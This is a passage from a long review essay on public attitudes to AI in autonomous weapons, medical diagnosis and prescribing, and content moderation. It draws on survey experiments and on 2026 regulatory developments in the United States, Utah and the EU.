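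When asked in a third survey, 57% of 1,037 Americans did think it would be harder to hold anyone legally accountable for civilians killed by an autonomous drone, and 55% said the same of moral responsibility. But those who thought so were no less likely to choose the autonomous drone. One sentence about accountable officers may have been too weak to reassure anyone, especially since few people see generals imprisoned for drone strikes.

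The dignity objection is that a machine does not understand what it means to take a life, and so treats its victims as objects. *Dehumanization and Public Support for Emerging Technologies on the Battlefield* (Lushenko, 2025) recounts a 2024 warning by the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots that remote platforms reduce people "to data points". A month after the main experiment, Rosendorf and colleagues asked 836 of the participants whether even terrorists deserve dignity, whether only humans should be allowed to kill humans, and whether an automated execution machine would violate prisoners' dignity more seriously. People who scored higher on these questions were less likely to have chosen the autonomous drone, but this association disappeared among those who had read that the drone was more accurate.

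This measure is a little circular, because someone who thinks only humans should kill humans has more or less answered the drone question already. Philosophers use the word "dignity" for this objection, but the public may not. In the survey of 1,037 people, 71% saw no difference in dignity between the two drones, but 41% thought it less ethical for a computer program to kill someone than for a human pilot to do it. Nobody in the control group used the word "dignity", though one person wrote that killing "needs to be done by human hands".

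### Why drones did no worse than cars

These results are hard to reconcile with the conjoint experiment by Kreps and colleagues, in which support for armed drones was statistically indistinguishable from support for cars. At least three things might explain the discrepancy.

Respondents may have liked drones because they protect their own side's soldiers. *Risks and Benefits of Autonomous Weapon Systems* reports an experiment by Horowitz in which opposition to autonomous weapons fell from 48% to 27% when the weapons protected US soldiers and worked better than remote-controlled ones. The political scientist Charli Carpenter criticised this framing in *How Not to Measure the Public Conscience* (Duck of Minerva, 2016). Because the weapons were also more effective, the drop can't be credited to protection alone. Protecting soldiers could explain why people support armed drones, but not why they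 would let the drones choose targets, since remote-controlled drones also keep soldiers out of danger. In the Nigerian scenario both kinds did so, and hardly anyone wanted the autonomous one.

Vague wording is an explanation with more evidence behind it. The conjoint experiment gave an accuracy figure but didn't mention a village or civilians. Jungherr and colleagues' respondents mostly leaned towards accepting an autonomous defence system that destroys "enemy units". Eriksson and colleagues' respondents, who read only about AI making decisions on launching bombs or missiles, firmly rejected the idea. The samples differ, but people's answers evidently depend a great deal on whether they picture a defensive system or a bombing raid.

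The form of the question can also turn a mild preference into a large majority. Someone who would rate a human-controlled drone 3.2 out of 5 and an autonomous one 3.1 will choose the human every time in a direct comparison. Full autonomy lowered support by only 0.13 points in the conjoint experiment, but if that small dislike is widespread, 93% of respondents could still choose the human pilot.

Ignorance about drones is a plausible but untested explanation. People who believe that today's drones already pick their own targets would see nothing new in full autonomy. Ipsos told respondents that humans select and attack the targets of current drones, and 61% opposed autonomous weapons. The Nigerian scenario also explained this difference between current drones and autonomous weapons. But neither study compared people who had read the explanation with people who hadn't, and the explanation also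 draws attention to the lack of human control. A study could test the effect of the explanation by giving it to a random half of respondents.

### General views of AI and views of lethal autonomy

Most people know AI from chatbots rather than from battlefields, so their opinion of military AI could just be their opinion of AI. Jungherr and colleagues tested this against two alternatives, a principled objection to machines that make life-and-death decisions and a general willingness to use military force. They averaged each person's ratings of the six military uses of AI and estimated how the average changed with each attitude. All the scales run from 1 to 7:

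| Attitude | Change in support for each additional point |
|---|---|
| AI benefits society | +0.45 |
| Military force is sometimes necessary | +0.17 |
| AI is risky for society | +0.10 |
| Machines should never make life-and-death decisions | −0.01 |

The belief that AI is beneficial was by far the best predictor of support for the six uses together, and the principled objection did not predict support. That is partly because the six uses include analysing satellite images and recommending evacuation routes, which an opponent of killer robots need not oppose. For the fully autonomous lethal system alone, the objection did predict lower support, with a standardised weight of −0.17, but belief in AI's benefits had a weight about four times as large (0.74). The objection might have had a larger effect for an offensive weapon.

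People who worried that AI would take jobs, manipulate voters, escape human control or threaten humanity were slightly more supportive of military AI, which is a problem for any simple theory of dread. Jungherr and colleagues suggest that some respondents think their own army can't do without a technology this powerful. Another possibility is that some people tend to give high ratings to any survey question, which would make unrelated answers rise together. This habit would also hide some of the effect of the principled objection, because those people would both agree with the objection and approve of the weapon.

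### Separating dread from a moral objection

Better performance can address the objection that autonomous weapons hit the wrong people, but not the objection that no machine should decide to kill. *Morally opposed?* (Horowitz and Maxey, 2026) reports both kinds of opposition in two American surveys. Moral conviction was common, but some attitudes depended on outcomes, especially the protection of civilians.

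The size of each group is uncertain, but two rough estimates are similar. According to Amnesty International (2019), 66% of opponents in the 26-country survey were most concerned that the weapons would "cross a moral line", and 52% of Americans were opposed. If American opponents gave that reason as often as opponents overall, about 34% of Americans had a moral objection (0.66 × 0.52). About the same share of Americans stuck with the human pilot when the autonomous drone was much more accurate. The match may be a coincidence, because the surveys used different samples and questions.

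This kind of moral objection extends beyond weapons. Bigman and Gray's *People are averse to machines making moral decisions* reports nine studies, which found that people resisted machines making such decisions in driving, law, medicine and war, partly because they think machines lack a complete mind. If that is why people object, they would still find an autonomous weapon unacceptable even if it never missed.

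These experiments don't establish whether better performance reduces dread, because none of them measured dread. They show that people care about errors, which is possible without feeling dread. Greater accuracy also leaves most of the qualities associated with dread unchanged. A more precise missile is just as deadly to the person it hits and just as hard to escape. It does reduce the danger to bystanders, so a villager who lives near a military base has reason to dread it less, if the villager believes the claims about its accuracy.

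People can also be averse to a whole category of weapon. In *Too brutal for war*, Allison, Herzog and Sukin (2026) asked 1,046 Americans about military strikes that varied in weapon, civilian casualties and effectiveness. Casualties mattered most, but when casualties and effectiveness were equal, people preferred conventional weapons to cluster munitions, and cluster munitions to chemical, biological and nuclear weapons. They often supported a strike with a favoured weapon over a less lethal strike with a disfavoured one. The study didn't include autonomous weapons. If people disfavoured those as a category too, a good accuracy record would raise support less than it did in the Nigerian scenario, where a slight advantage was enough for most people.

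Chan and Kurtis's planned experiment on autonomous weapons and AI judges should measure the two kinds of opposition more directly. Participants say how much better the AI would have to be on each of three outcomes before they would switch to it. For weapons, the outcomes are military success, civilian protection and cost. Someone who would switch for a 5% improvement in civilian protection has an objection that depends on performance, while someone who refuses every improvement on every outcome appears to object on principle.

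The scale stops at an improvement of 100%. If participants take that to mean twice as good, it corresponds to a risk adjustment factor of 2, less than half the factor that Koreans and Chinese implicitly demanded of self-driving cars. Some people who seem to reject AI on principle might therefore accept it if it performed five times as well.

To check whether people mean what they say, Chan and Kurtis also let them change a $100 donation to an organisation that opposes AI in their domain, such as Stop Killer Robots. Participants earn the largest bonus, 75 cents, if they leave the donation alone, and nothing if they cancel or double it. Chan and Kurtis carry out one participant's decision. The bonus is small, but most surveys put no money at stake.

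### The rules on autonomous weapons

The main American rules set no acceptable error rate for autonomous weapons, whereas the standards for self-driving cars at least compare the machine with a human. The Pentagon's Directive 3000.09, from 2012, allows weapons that attack without further human approval, subject to testing and review, but it requires that commanders and operators can exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment" over the use of force. That phrase has lacked a clear definition, according to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026). A commander who carefully decides where and when to release an autonomous weapon might meet the requirement without seeing any of the targets.

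On 5 June 2026, a presidential memorandum gave the Pentagon 90 days to update the directive and ordered yearly reviews after that. A week later, Senator Ruben Gallego (2026) wrote to Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth that a rapid update could endanger American and allied troops, and asked what would offset the risks if the update shortened testing or limited human judgment. The military has been preparing to use more of these weapons. Hegseth proposed an Autonomous Warfare Command in the autumn, and an internal memo set near-term deadlines for organising it, according to Vincent (2026).

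The draft defence bill that the Senate Armed Services Committee finished in June 2026 would set a more specific standard. Operators would have to be able to supervise a weapon, intervene and shut it down, and the weapon would have to record how it selected targets. The Pentagon would have to collect data on failures and near misses. The draft would forbid the use of AI for any decision to launch a nuclear weapon, which is close to the use that Eriksson and colleagues' respondents found least acceptable. For other weapons, the committee endorses autonomy in the draft and urges the Pentagon to "maximize uses" of it. The office that would test the systems faced a proposed budget cut of two thirds.

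No binding international law deals specifically with autonomous weapons, according to GIGA (2026), a German research institute. Countries have discussed them since 2013 under the UN Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, and set up a group of governmental experts in 2016. CIGI's *When Algorithms Accelerate War, What Happens to Human Judgment?* describes broad agreement that existing humanitarian law applies to AI-enabled weapons. That law already forbids deliberate attacks on civilians, whether a person or a machine chooses the target. Governments disagree about whether autonomy needs separate limits, and CIGI's *Prospects Have Dimmed for Autonomous Weapons Guardrails* cites the American pursuit of dominance in these weapons as one reason for pessimism.

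Some limits come from companies instead. In early 2026 the Pentagon and the AI company Anthropic disagreed publicly over restrictions Anthropic wanted on military uses of its models. In a poll of Americans that February by the technology think tank ITIF (2026), 53% said AI companies should be allowed to restrict uses such as autonomous weapons or domestic surveillance, while 29% said companies should have to give the military full access.

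### Human approval in the Iran war

Rules that rely on human judgment work only if the human has time to judge, which the American air strikes on Iran in 2026 called into question. Newsweek's *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* reported in November that Palantir's targeting system, Maven, had helped the United States strike more than 1,000 targets in 24 hours. One strike during the war killed about 120 children at a school in Minab. Press reports citing US officials blame outdated intelligence, ignored warnings and too much reliance on AI.

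Maven was not officially an autonomous weapon. Anthropic's model Claude reportedly ran within it, and the company's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said a human makes the final decision, as The Next Web reported in June. Directive 3000.09 defines an autonomous weapon as one that selects and engages targets without further operator intervention. CSIS argues that this definition should explicitly cover targeting software as well as drones and missiles. The wider definition would still exclude a system whose user approves each strike.

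A thousand targets in a day leaves 86 seconds for each, or about 14 minutes if ten teams work in parallel. The real time could be much longer, since planners may have prepared many targets in advance. Still, people who mostly monitor a machine tend to lose track of the situation. The faster the software proposes targets, the more tempted they are to approve them without checking, until their approval becomes a formality.

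No one has proved that this happened at Minab. The Pentagon had not released its findings by 26 November. Palantir says there is no evidence that its software was at fault, according to Outlook India. Amodei said he did not know what role, if any, Claude had in the strike. Outdated intelligence could also have misled officers who used no AI. To show over-reliance, investigators would need to know what the system recommended, what warnings the officers saw and how long they spent on the decision.

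Surveys that describe a human in the loop leave out all of this. Jungherr and colleagues' respondents preferred AI that identifies targets to AI that attacks by itself, but they answered a month before the war began and may have pictured an analyst with plenty of time to check each target.

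## Benefit and trust in experts: medical AI

People dread surgery more than driving and feel they have less control over it, yet in the 2013 ratings they asked for a smaller increase in safety from surgery than from cars. In the conjoint experiment by Kreps and colleagues, AI in surgery got about as much support as AI in cars. If dread and lack of control alone explained these results, people should have asked for a larger increase in safety from surgery and supported AI less in surgery than in cars.

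People's tolerance of medical AI has limits. Eriksson and colleagues' respondents gave a surgical robot with no doctor present 1.90 out of 7, far below a driverless car. But hardly anyone has encountered such a robot. *Artificial Intelligence in Oncologic Thoracic Surgery* reports that 86% of the surgical robots cleared by the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) work at the lowest level of autonomy, where the surgeon controls every movement. Another 6% can carry out a task such as suturing while a surgeon supervises. *Convergence of need technology and culture driving the era of physical AI* places a few robots between these two groups, which tie knots or drill bone once the surgeon has supplied all the settings. A person who approves of "AI in surgery" may well be picturing one of these machines, with a surgeon at the controls.

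One explanation for this tolerance is that the person who takes the risk also gets a large benefit. A patient with a failing heart valve might die in the operation but stands to gain a working valve, whereas a cyclist hit by a driverless taxi gains nothing from the ride. The other explanation is that surgical patients have already handed control to someone else, so automation mostly changes who has control rather than taking it from the patient. This second explanation is an inference from people's ratings of surgery, and the evidence for it is mixed.

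### Feelings, risks and benefits

In 1994 the psychologists Ali Alhakami and Paul Slovic reported that the riskier people thought a technology was, the less beneficial they thought it. Yet the riskier technologies still in use may be the more useful ones, since a dangerous technology with no benefits would probably not last long. The affect heuristic would explain people's judgments of risk and benefit, since both would come from the same overall feeling about the technology. Someone who hates pesticides will rate them as dangerous and useless, even though a chemical that kills insects well could easily be both dangerous and useful.

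Melissa Finucane, Alhakami, Slovic and a colleague tested the idea in 2000. The inverse link between perceived risk and perceived benefit grew stronger when people had to answer under time pressure, which limits analysis. In another test, people read about only the risks or only the benefits of a technology such as nuclear power. Those who read that the benefits were high tended to lower their estimate of the risk, although they had learned nothing new about it.

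Good news about what medical AI can do might therefore make it seem safer, whether or not it is. But the affect heuristic doesn't explain attitudes to surgery. If it did, people who dread operations should also see little benefit in them. In 2013, however, people rated surgery as more beneficial than cars, so they seem able to recognize the benefits of something that frightens them.

Brauner, Glawe and colleagues (2024), in *Mapping Public Perception of Artificial Intelligence*, measured how people weigh the two. They showed 1,100 Germans, a sample chosen to represent the population, short statements about what AI will do in ten years. There were 71 statements, and each person rated 15 of them on personal risk, benefit and overall value, meaning how positive or negative the development would be. The scores run from −100 to +100, and these five statements come closest to the fields compared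 here:

| In ten years, AI… | Risk | Benefit | Overall value |
|---|---|---|---|
| carries out medical diagnoses | 20.9 | 32.3 | 16.0 |
| independently drives automobiles | 36.1 | 22.3 | 3.6 |
| decides on medical treatments | 45.9 | 5.8 | −15.1 |
| controls what messages we receive | 56.4 | −18.2 | −40.7 |
| determines warfare | 66.4 | −23.0 | −50.6 |

Medical diagnosis had the highest benefit score of all 71 statements. Across the list, people tended to see riskier developments as less beneficial (a correlation of −0.52), as the affect heuristic predicts. Ten extra points of benefit went with about seven more points of overall value (a weight of 0.71), and ten extra points of risk with about five fewer (a weight of −0.50). Overall value did not depend on how likely people thought a development was.

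These weights help to explain why Germans liked the idea of AI that diagnoses but disliked the idea of AI that decides on treatment. Perceived risk is 25 points higher for treatment decisions, which lowers the predicted value by about 13 points (0.50 × 25). Perceived benefit is 26.5 points lower, which lowers the predicted value by another 19 (0.71 × 26.5). The total predicted difference is about 32 points, and the actual difference is 31.

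The large drop in perceived benefit is odd, because a treatment decision matters to a patient at least as much as a diagnosis does. The ratings fit two explanations. People may dislike the thought of a machine in charge and so rate it as less useful as well as less safe. Or they may think, sensibly, that a computer is better suited to reading a scan than to judging whether an 85-year-old would want chemotherapy.

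#### What a 96% fit means

Perceived risk and benefit together accounted for 96% of the variation in overall value. Like the 91.4% in Eriksson and colleagues' survey, this figure describes averages, here of about 230 people each (1,100 × 15 / 71). It therefore shows how well perceived risk and benefit predict which developments Germans as a group will like, not what an individual will think. Brauner and colleagues could explain only 6% to 10% of the differences between individuals by their age, gender and attitudes to technology.

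As with Eriksson and colleagues' respondents, a general liking for a development could also influence every answer. A good fit is easier to achieve because the list includes extremes such as "improves our health", which has a benefit built in, and "is misused by criminals", which almost nobody could welcome.

The two medical statements in the table are within three points of the values that the researchers' equation gives for them, so the medical setting itself adds no noticeable bonus. Germans like AI diagnosis because they think it is useful and not very risky. This supports the benefit explanation but doesn't explain why people see those risks and benefits. Someone who values better diagnoses might still find it unacceptable for a hospital to replace its radiologists with AI.

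### Detecting, recommending and deciding

If patients have already given up control, it should matter little to them whether a doctor or an AI makes the decisions. Kieslich, Lünich and Marcinkowski (2020), in *The Threats of Artificial Intelligence Scale (TAI)*, provide a rough test. In autumn 2019 they randomly assigned 891 Germans to think about AI in medicine, lending or hiring. Participants rated how threatening they found an AI that recognises something (such as a disease), predicts how it will develop, recommends an action or decides on one. Each function had three questions, answered from 1 (not threatening) to 5 (very threatening), and the table averages them:

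| What the AI does | Medicine | Lending | Hiring |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recognises | 1.92 | 3.09 | 3.17 |
| Predicts | 2.27 | 2.77 | 3.69 |
| Recommends | 2.35 | 3.10 | 3.24 |
| Decides | 3.83 | 4.03 | 4.34 |

Medical AI seemed less threatening than hiring AI, whatever function it performed. It also seemed less threatening than lending AI, except when the AI made the decision, where the difference was not statistically significant (p = 0.14). In all three domains, making decisions was by far the most threatening function.

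These results fit poorly with the control explanation. Perceived threat rose by 1.48 points in medicine when the AI decided instead of recommending, compared with 0.93 in lending and 1.10 in hiring. So people minded losing the human decision-maker most in the domain where they supposedly had the least control to lose. Part of the difference may come from the scale, since the ratings for lending and hiring started higher and had less room to rise. But even a starting rating of 3.1 left almost two points of room, more than the increase in medicine.

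Like patients, loan and job applicants don't control the decisions made about them. If AI seemed harmless wherever someone else already had control, it would seem equally harmless in medicine, lending and hiring. But doctors, unlike loan officers, are supposed to be on the side of the person they are deciding about. Patients may therefore be reassured because they have handed control to an expert who wants them to get well.

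The control explanation also fits some parts of medicine better than others. A patient can refuse an operation or ask for a second opinion until the anaesthetic takes effect. Some participants may have taken "decide on medical treatment" to mean that the AI would overrule the patient as well as the doctor. Kieslich and colleagues suggest that people find AI making decisions so threatening because humans lose their autonomy, though they call this a hypothesis.

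The sample was well educated (82% had the highest German school certificate) and answered three years before ChatGPT appeared, so the levels may have changed. The comparison between domains is more trustworthy than the levels because participants were randomly assigned. Greater perceived threat went with about the same small increase in fear in each domain. This suggests that people see AI as less of a threat in medicine until it starts making the decisions, not that they are braver about it there.

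### Does trust in doctors help AI?

Trust explained much of people's reluctance to accept the risk of a driverless taxi. In medicine, trust in doctors could either raise or lower acceptance of AI. Patients might extend that trust to the tools their doctors choose, or they might see any replacement for the doctor as worse.

*Beyond the machine* (Pickering, Hansen and Sunahara, 2026) provides some support for the first idea. In a survey of 3,235 people in Japan and the United Kingdom, those who trusted university scientists, the government and other people also had more trust in AI, even after the researchers accounted for demographic differences and attitudes to AI. But the survey was about AI in general, and some people may trust both scientists and AI just because they are trusting by temperament.

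Alasmari, Alruwaili and colleagues (2025), in *Demographic influences on trust in artificial intelligence across cognitive domains*, found that 56.7% of their 335 participants would trust a doctor's judgment over an AI's recommendation on treatment, while 42.1% would trust a human driver over a self-driving car. But the driving question was about which route to take to avoid traffic, and many people already use their phones to choose a route, so the difference is weak evidence that people accept AI less readily in medicine. The participants also came from university networks and the researchers' own social circles.

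Both effects of trust could exist at once, and which one matters more could depend on whether the doctor is still involved. Patients who trust their doctor can extend some of that trust to an AI the doctor uses, but they would judge an AI that replaces the doctor against the doctor they trust. This would explain why perceived threat rises sharply when AI goes from recommending to deciding. It would also fit the finding by Wheeler and colleagues that many people are happy to delegate most of a task as long as a person has the final say.

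### Patients who feel unique

Patients can believe that an AI is usually right and still doubt that it will be right in their own case. In 2019 the marketing researchers Chiara Longoni, Andrea Bonezzi and Carey Morewedge named this worry "uniqueness neglect", the belief that a machine treats everyone as an average case and misses what is different about each patient.

In one experiment, researchers offered students a free stress assessment. About 40% signed up when a physician would do the assessment, but only about a quarter did when a computer would, although both groups read that the method was equally accurate. This is better evidence than a rating on a scale, because the students were deciding whether to use a real service.

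Further experiments supported the explanation. Resistance to medical AI was stronger among people who saw themselves as more different from others. It faded when the researchers described the AI as tailoring its advice to each patient's characteristics, or when a physician made the final decision with the AI's help.

None of the nine scales in the original psychometric questionnaire measures this worry. The closest is probably the one on how well scientists understand a risk, but a patient can accept that scientists know the average risk precisely and still want to know the risk for someone with two other illnesses and an allergy. A hospital would reassure such patients more by publishing how well the AI performs for people like them than by repeating its overall accuracy. Doctors also reason from averages, and a busy doctor may have less information about the patient than the software has.

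Uniqueness neglect could also explain why people mind AI less when it detects a disease than when it chooses a treatment. The right treatment can depend on a patient's job, family and wishes, none of which affect whether a scan shows a tumour.

### Diagnosis without a doctor's reading

American regulators have let some AI systems diagnose patients alone, though only for narrow tasks. The first was IDx-DR, now called LumineticsCore, which checks photographs of the retina for eye disease caused by diabetes, without needing a doctor to interpret them. *Active Learning Under Expert-Budget Constraints* gives the results of its main trial, which screened 900 patients in primary-care offices. The system flagged 87.2% of patients with the disease (its sensitivity) and cleared 90.7% of those without it (its specificity).

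Suppose that 200 of 1,000 people with diabetes have the disease. The system would find 174 of them and miss 26. It would also send 74 people without the disease to an eye specialist. A false alarm leads to an unnecessary appointment, and a later screening may catch a missed case before the patient loses any sight. These mistakes are therefore easier to correct than a surgeon's, and many patients would otherwise have no eye examination. In a later trial with young people, an autonomous AI raised the share who completed their screening to 100%.

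*Growth, Specialty Distribution, and Regulatory Pathways of Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Medical Devices* describes the three main routes by which new devices reach the American market. High-risk devices need premarket approval, which requires evidence that they are safe and effective. A new kind of device with low to moderate risk can use the De Novo route, as IDx-DR did. A later device can then use the 510(k) route, which mainly requires it to be substantially equivalent to one already on sale. The first device in a category is therefore very important, because others can follow it with less evidence.

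None of these routes ensures that anyone has shown a benefit to patients. By December 2025 the FDA had cleared or approved 1,357 devices with AI. Lunde (2026), in *1,357 AI medical devices cleared, 3 actually tested on patient outcomes*, could link only 34 of them to registered prospective trials, and only three to studies of outcomes such as deaths or hospital readmissions. The rest may well help patients, but detecting a disease more accurately doesn't help unless someone treats the patient differently as a result. The public thinks highly of the benefits of AI diagnosis, but most of those benefits haven't yet been shown.

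Some software is exempt from device review because it only supports a clinician's decision. To qualify, it must, among other conditions, let the clinician independently review the basis for its recommendations. The FDA's 2026 guidance appears to widen this exemption, which may now cover some predictions of a patient's risk that the FDA would previously have regulated, according to AuntMinnie's *LLMs in radiology may find opening in updated FDA guidance*. The public worries less about AI that advises a doctor than about AI that makes the decision, and the law likewise regulates advice less strictly, but a hurried doctor may follow bad advice without checking it.

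### AI prescriptions in Utah

Utah has gone further than the FDA. Since January 2026, a chatbot called Doctronic has handled requests to renew prescriptions there, under a 2024 law that lets the state temporarily waive rules to test AI. The Utah Department of Commerce's *Medical Board Doctronic Response* (2026) explains that companies must first submit a deployment and safety plan. The chatbot asks patients about their medical history and checks a national pharmacy database for a valid prescription. It can't issue new prescriptions, change a treatment or renew controlled drugs. In July, Perrone's *Is AI ready to take over your prescriptions?* (2026) reported that the FDA had not authorised any AI chatbot and that Doctronic's executives would not say whether they had sought authorisation.

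The plan is to withdraw doctors gradually. In the first phase they review every request, in the second they check 10% of cases, and in the third a random sample. Seven months after launch, the pilot was still in its first phase, according to Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic’s AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah*.

At the rates seen in the first five months, the AI would recommend renewal in 720 of 1,000 requests, and the first doctor would agree in about 655 of those (91%). In the other 65, the doctor would ask for more information and a second doctor would look at the case. Neither doctor would find renewal appropriate in about 22 cases (3% of the 720). The AI would refer the remaining 280 requests to a doctor, who would consider the referral overly cautious in 87 of them (31%).

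Doctronic's own physicians did these reviews, although the state has since commissioned an independent evaluation. The test was also generous, because it counted a renewal as appropriate if either of two doctors approved. *Healthcare AI*, the State of Utah's slides for its medical licensing board, reports that reviewers agree with the AI as often as with each other. This is somewhat reassuring, but the reviewers judged each case on information that the AI had gathered. If the chatbot failed to ask about a new stomach ulcer, it and two doctors could agree and all be wrong.

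Alan Smith, the family physician who heads the licensing board, worries about cases like the ulcer. He told Perrone that the list of renewable drugs includes blood thinners, which become dangerous in patients who develop internal bleeding, and that patients' circumstances have often changed after six months. His concern resembles the worry behind uniqueness neglect, but he is a doctor with a specific example. Smith and his colleagues learned of the programme from the news, and 11 board members wrote to the state in March asking it to stop the pilot. The state has since removed several drugs from the list, including one for irregular heartbeats.

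About three months into the pilot, the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement* page reported no serious safety incidents. It also reported no robust evidence of benefit, because most of those measurements were planned for later phases. Measuring safety first is a sensible way to protect patients. But the German ratings suggest that people care even more about benefit than about risk, and the office had little evidence of benefit beyond anecdotes about convenience.

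A second company, Nolla Health, announced in October 2026 that it had permission to let AI write first prescriptions, starting with acne. ABC News' *Utah medical company announces 'AI-powered prescriptions'* (2026) describes three stages. Two physicians must approve each prescription for the first 100 patients. For up to 500 more patients, the AI prescribes directly and a physician reviews every case afterwards, at least weekly. In the last stage, a physician reviews a 10% sample each month and every case involving a side effect or a referral to a doctor.

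Nolla may move to the next stage only with the state's approval, 95% agreement with physicians and no serious adverse events. Doctronic would miss the 95% target if only agreement with the first reviewer counted (91%) but meet it if agreement with either reviewer counted (97%), so the result depends on how the company measures agreement. Even if 500 patients have no serious events, the true rate could still be as high as about 1 in 170. That may be acceptable for acne cream, but blood thinners would require data from far more patients.

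Other companies are following. In *Utah's AI physician experiment expands*, Bruce (2026) counts four pilots in the state and reports that two large health systems, Intermountain and University of Utah Health, have agreed to take part. If patients extend their trust in institutions to AI, well-known hospitals could win more acceptance for these pilots than the start-ups could alone.

### Human oversight in Europe

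*Imaging AI Tools Now Triage 14 Conditions and File Reports* (Blake, 2026) describes a breast-screening system, made by the company Vara, that received European certification in September 2026 to report normal scans without a radiologist looking at them directly. The certificate covers 32 countries. Most women who attend screening don't have cancer, so this could save radiologists a lot of work. The serious error would be for the AI to report a cancer as normal, because no radiologist would read that scan. Participants in the German threat study found AI least threatening when it recognised a disease, but they may have assumed that a doctor would see the result.

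The European Union's AI Act, passed in 2024, treats AI as high-risk if it is part of a medical device that needs an outside body's approval. The maker must design it so that a person can understand its limits, override its output and stop it. Hospitals must assign oversight to people with the right training and authority. These duties did not yet apply to Vara when it received its certificate. They were originally due to apply to medical devices from August 2027, and in November 2025 the European Commission proposed a delay.

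When Brauner and colleagues asked Germans to pick the main priority for governing AI, 45.3% chose human control and supervision, and 13.0% chose transparency, the next most common answer. Many of those who chose human control probably had in mind a person who checks the AI's decisions. The Act requires only that a person be able to step in, but a radiologist can't override a "normal" report on a scan that nobody has opened. Oversight of an AI that clears scans on its own would have to take another form, such as having radiologists re-read a random sample of the cleared scans, or checking the AI's earlier reports when doctors find cancers between screenings.

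## Familiarity and understanding: content moderation

Software that deletes a post does not directly kill anyone. The author loses the post and perhaps an account, and a moderator can restore both. Content moderation should therefore score low on dread. If dread drives people's objections to AI, people should accept automated moderation more readily than self-driving cars or armed drones.

Nearly everyone with a social media account has been subject to automated moderation for years, but people still rate it below some other uses of AI. Germans valued AI that controls what messages people receive far below AI that drives cars, and a second experiment by Kreps and colleagues found that moderation did worse than both cars and drones. One possible reason is that few users understand how it works.

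### Six descriptions and a control group

The participants were the same 1,008 Americans who had just completed the conjoint experiment. Kreps and colleagues randomly divided them into seven groups of about 144 people each. The control group read only that advances in AI had led to new technologies. Each of the other six groups read about AI in armed drones, driverless cars or content moderation, and was told that it would either enhance human judgment or replace it.

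All six descriptions lowered support compared with the control. Describing the AI as replacing human judgment lowered support the most, by 18.5%, and lowered trust by 18.7%. In a regression that adjusts for people's characteristics, the fall in support was 0.66 points, about five times the effect of full autonomy in the conjoint experiment. Support was 8.9% higher when the AI would only enhance the moderators' judgment than when it would replace it, so roughly half of the fall came from mentioning AI moderation at all.

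The 18.5% compares support for AI in content moderation with support for AI in general, rather than with support for cars. People in the control group could picture any AI they liked, such as a cancer detector or a route planner, so naming any specific use might have lowered support. Still, support fell less for cars and drones than for moderation. People also supported drones more when the drones replaced human judgment than when they enhanced it, which is the opposite of what we would expect if dread shaped their support.

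Oddly, the same people had rated moderation about as highly as cars a few minutes earlier, in conjoint scenarios that always gave an accuracy figure. The later descriptions varied only the technology and its purpose, so people may have relied on their own impressions of how well moderation works.

### Did people reject what they didn't understand?

People who read about moderation reported less understanding than people who read about cars. When the AI would enhance human judgment, reported understanding was 10.1% above the control group's for cars and 0.9% above it for moderation. But when the AI would replace humans, the figures were 5.7% and 4.8%. The description of AI replacing human moderators produced the largest fall in support, even though people said they understood it almost as well as the one about driverless cars.

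The two moderation groups fit this explanation even less well. People who read about AI that replaces moderators reported about four points more understanding than those who read about AI that helps moderators, yet their support was about nine points lower. The difference in understanding may be due to chance. The question was also a poor measure, because it asked whether people understood AI across domains, not whether they understood moderation. A link might have appeared with a better question, but there is none in these answers.

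Kreps and colleagues also measured five beliefs that might explain the fall in support. People who had read about moderation without humans were less likely than the control group to think that:

- AI's benefits would outweigh its risks (by 15.9%)
- they would miss out by not using it (13.9%)
- proper safeguards would exist in future (13.7%)
- AI was an effective substitute for people doing the same task (12%)

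In a mediation analysis, each of these four beliefs accounted for part of the lower support, but the fifth, about transparency, accounted for no detectable part. People seem to have doubted the quality of AI moderation whether or not they could see how it worked.

Mediation analysis has a well-known weakness, which Kreps and colleagues acknowledge. They could randomly assign the descriptions but not the beliefs. For example, a description of AI moderation might revive someone's resentment of Facebook for deleting a joke, lowering both their support and their opinion of the benefits. The analysis would then wrongly attribute the drop in support to that opinion. Critics argue that the method therefore overstates the role of such beliefs. A stronger test would give a random half of participants good evidence that AI moderation works and check whether their support rises.

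### Knowledge and experience

"Familiarity" can mean knowing about a technology or having experience of it, and moderation gives people much more experience than knowledge. If experience alone made people accept AI, moderation should be among its most popular uses. That experience is also skewed toward errors, because users notice abusive posts that stay up and harmless ones that disappear but never see the posts that software correctly removes.

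Horowitz, Kahn and colleagues (2023), in *Adopting AI*, measured knowledge and experience separately, though not for moderation. They surveyed 1,000 Americans in 2018 and another 1,000 in 2020 about autonomous vehicles, surgery, weapons and cyber defence. Participants rated their support from 1 to 4. In 2020 they also said whether they used AI at home or at work, and whether they used services that recommend music or films, and they answered two questions that tested their knowledge of AI. The last three columns show how much support changed with each measure in 2020, after adjustment for age, education, politics and other characteristics:

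| Autonomous technology | Support, 2018 | Support, 2020 | Uses AI at home or work (each) | Uses AI recommendations | Each correct answer about AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cyber defence | 2.57 | 2.36 | +0.08 | +0.12 | +0.04 |
| Surgery | 2.48 | 2.37 | +0.20 | +0.20 | 0.00 |
| Vehicles | 2.35 | 2.41 | +0.16 | +0.20 | +0.02 |
| Weapons | 2.20 | 2.03 | +0.09 | +0.02 | −0.14 |

People who used AI were clearly more supportive of autonomous vehicles and surgery. Knowledge of AI made no detectable difference in those two areas, but it was associated with less support for autonomous weapons. Horowitz and colleagues suspect that the knowledge questions were too hard to measure knowledge precisely. An imprecise measure usually hides effects, though, so the negative result for weapons deserves some attention. People who know more about AI may know more about how it fails, and a failure matters more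 in a missile than in a film recommendation.

Horowitz and colleagues combined all the measures into one index of familiarity. Compared with people who had low scores, support among people with high scores was 9% higher for autonomous vehicles, 10% higher for surgery and 6% higher for cyber defence. There was no reliable difference for weapons. They suggest that most people know autonomous weapons from films and campaigns, and will never use one.

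#### When familiarity lowers support

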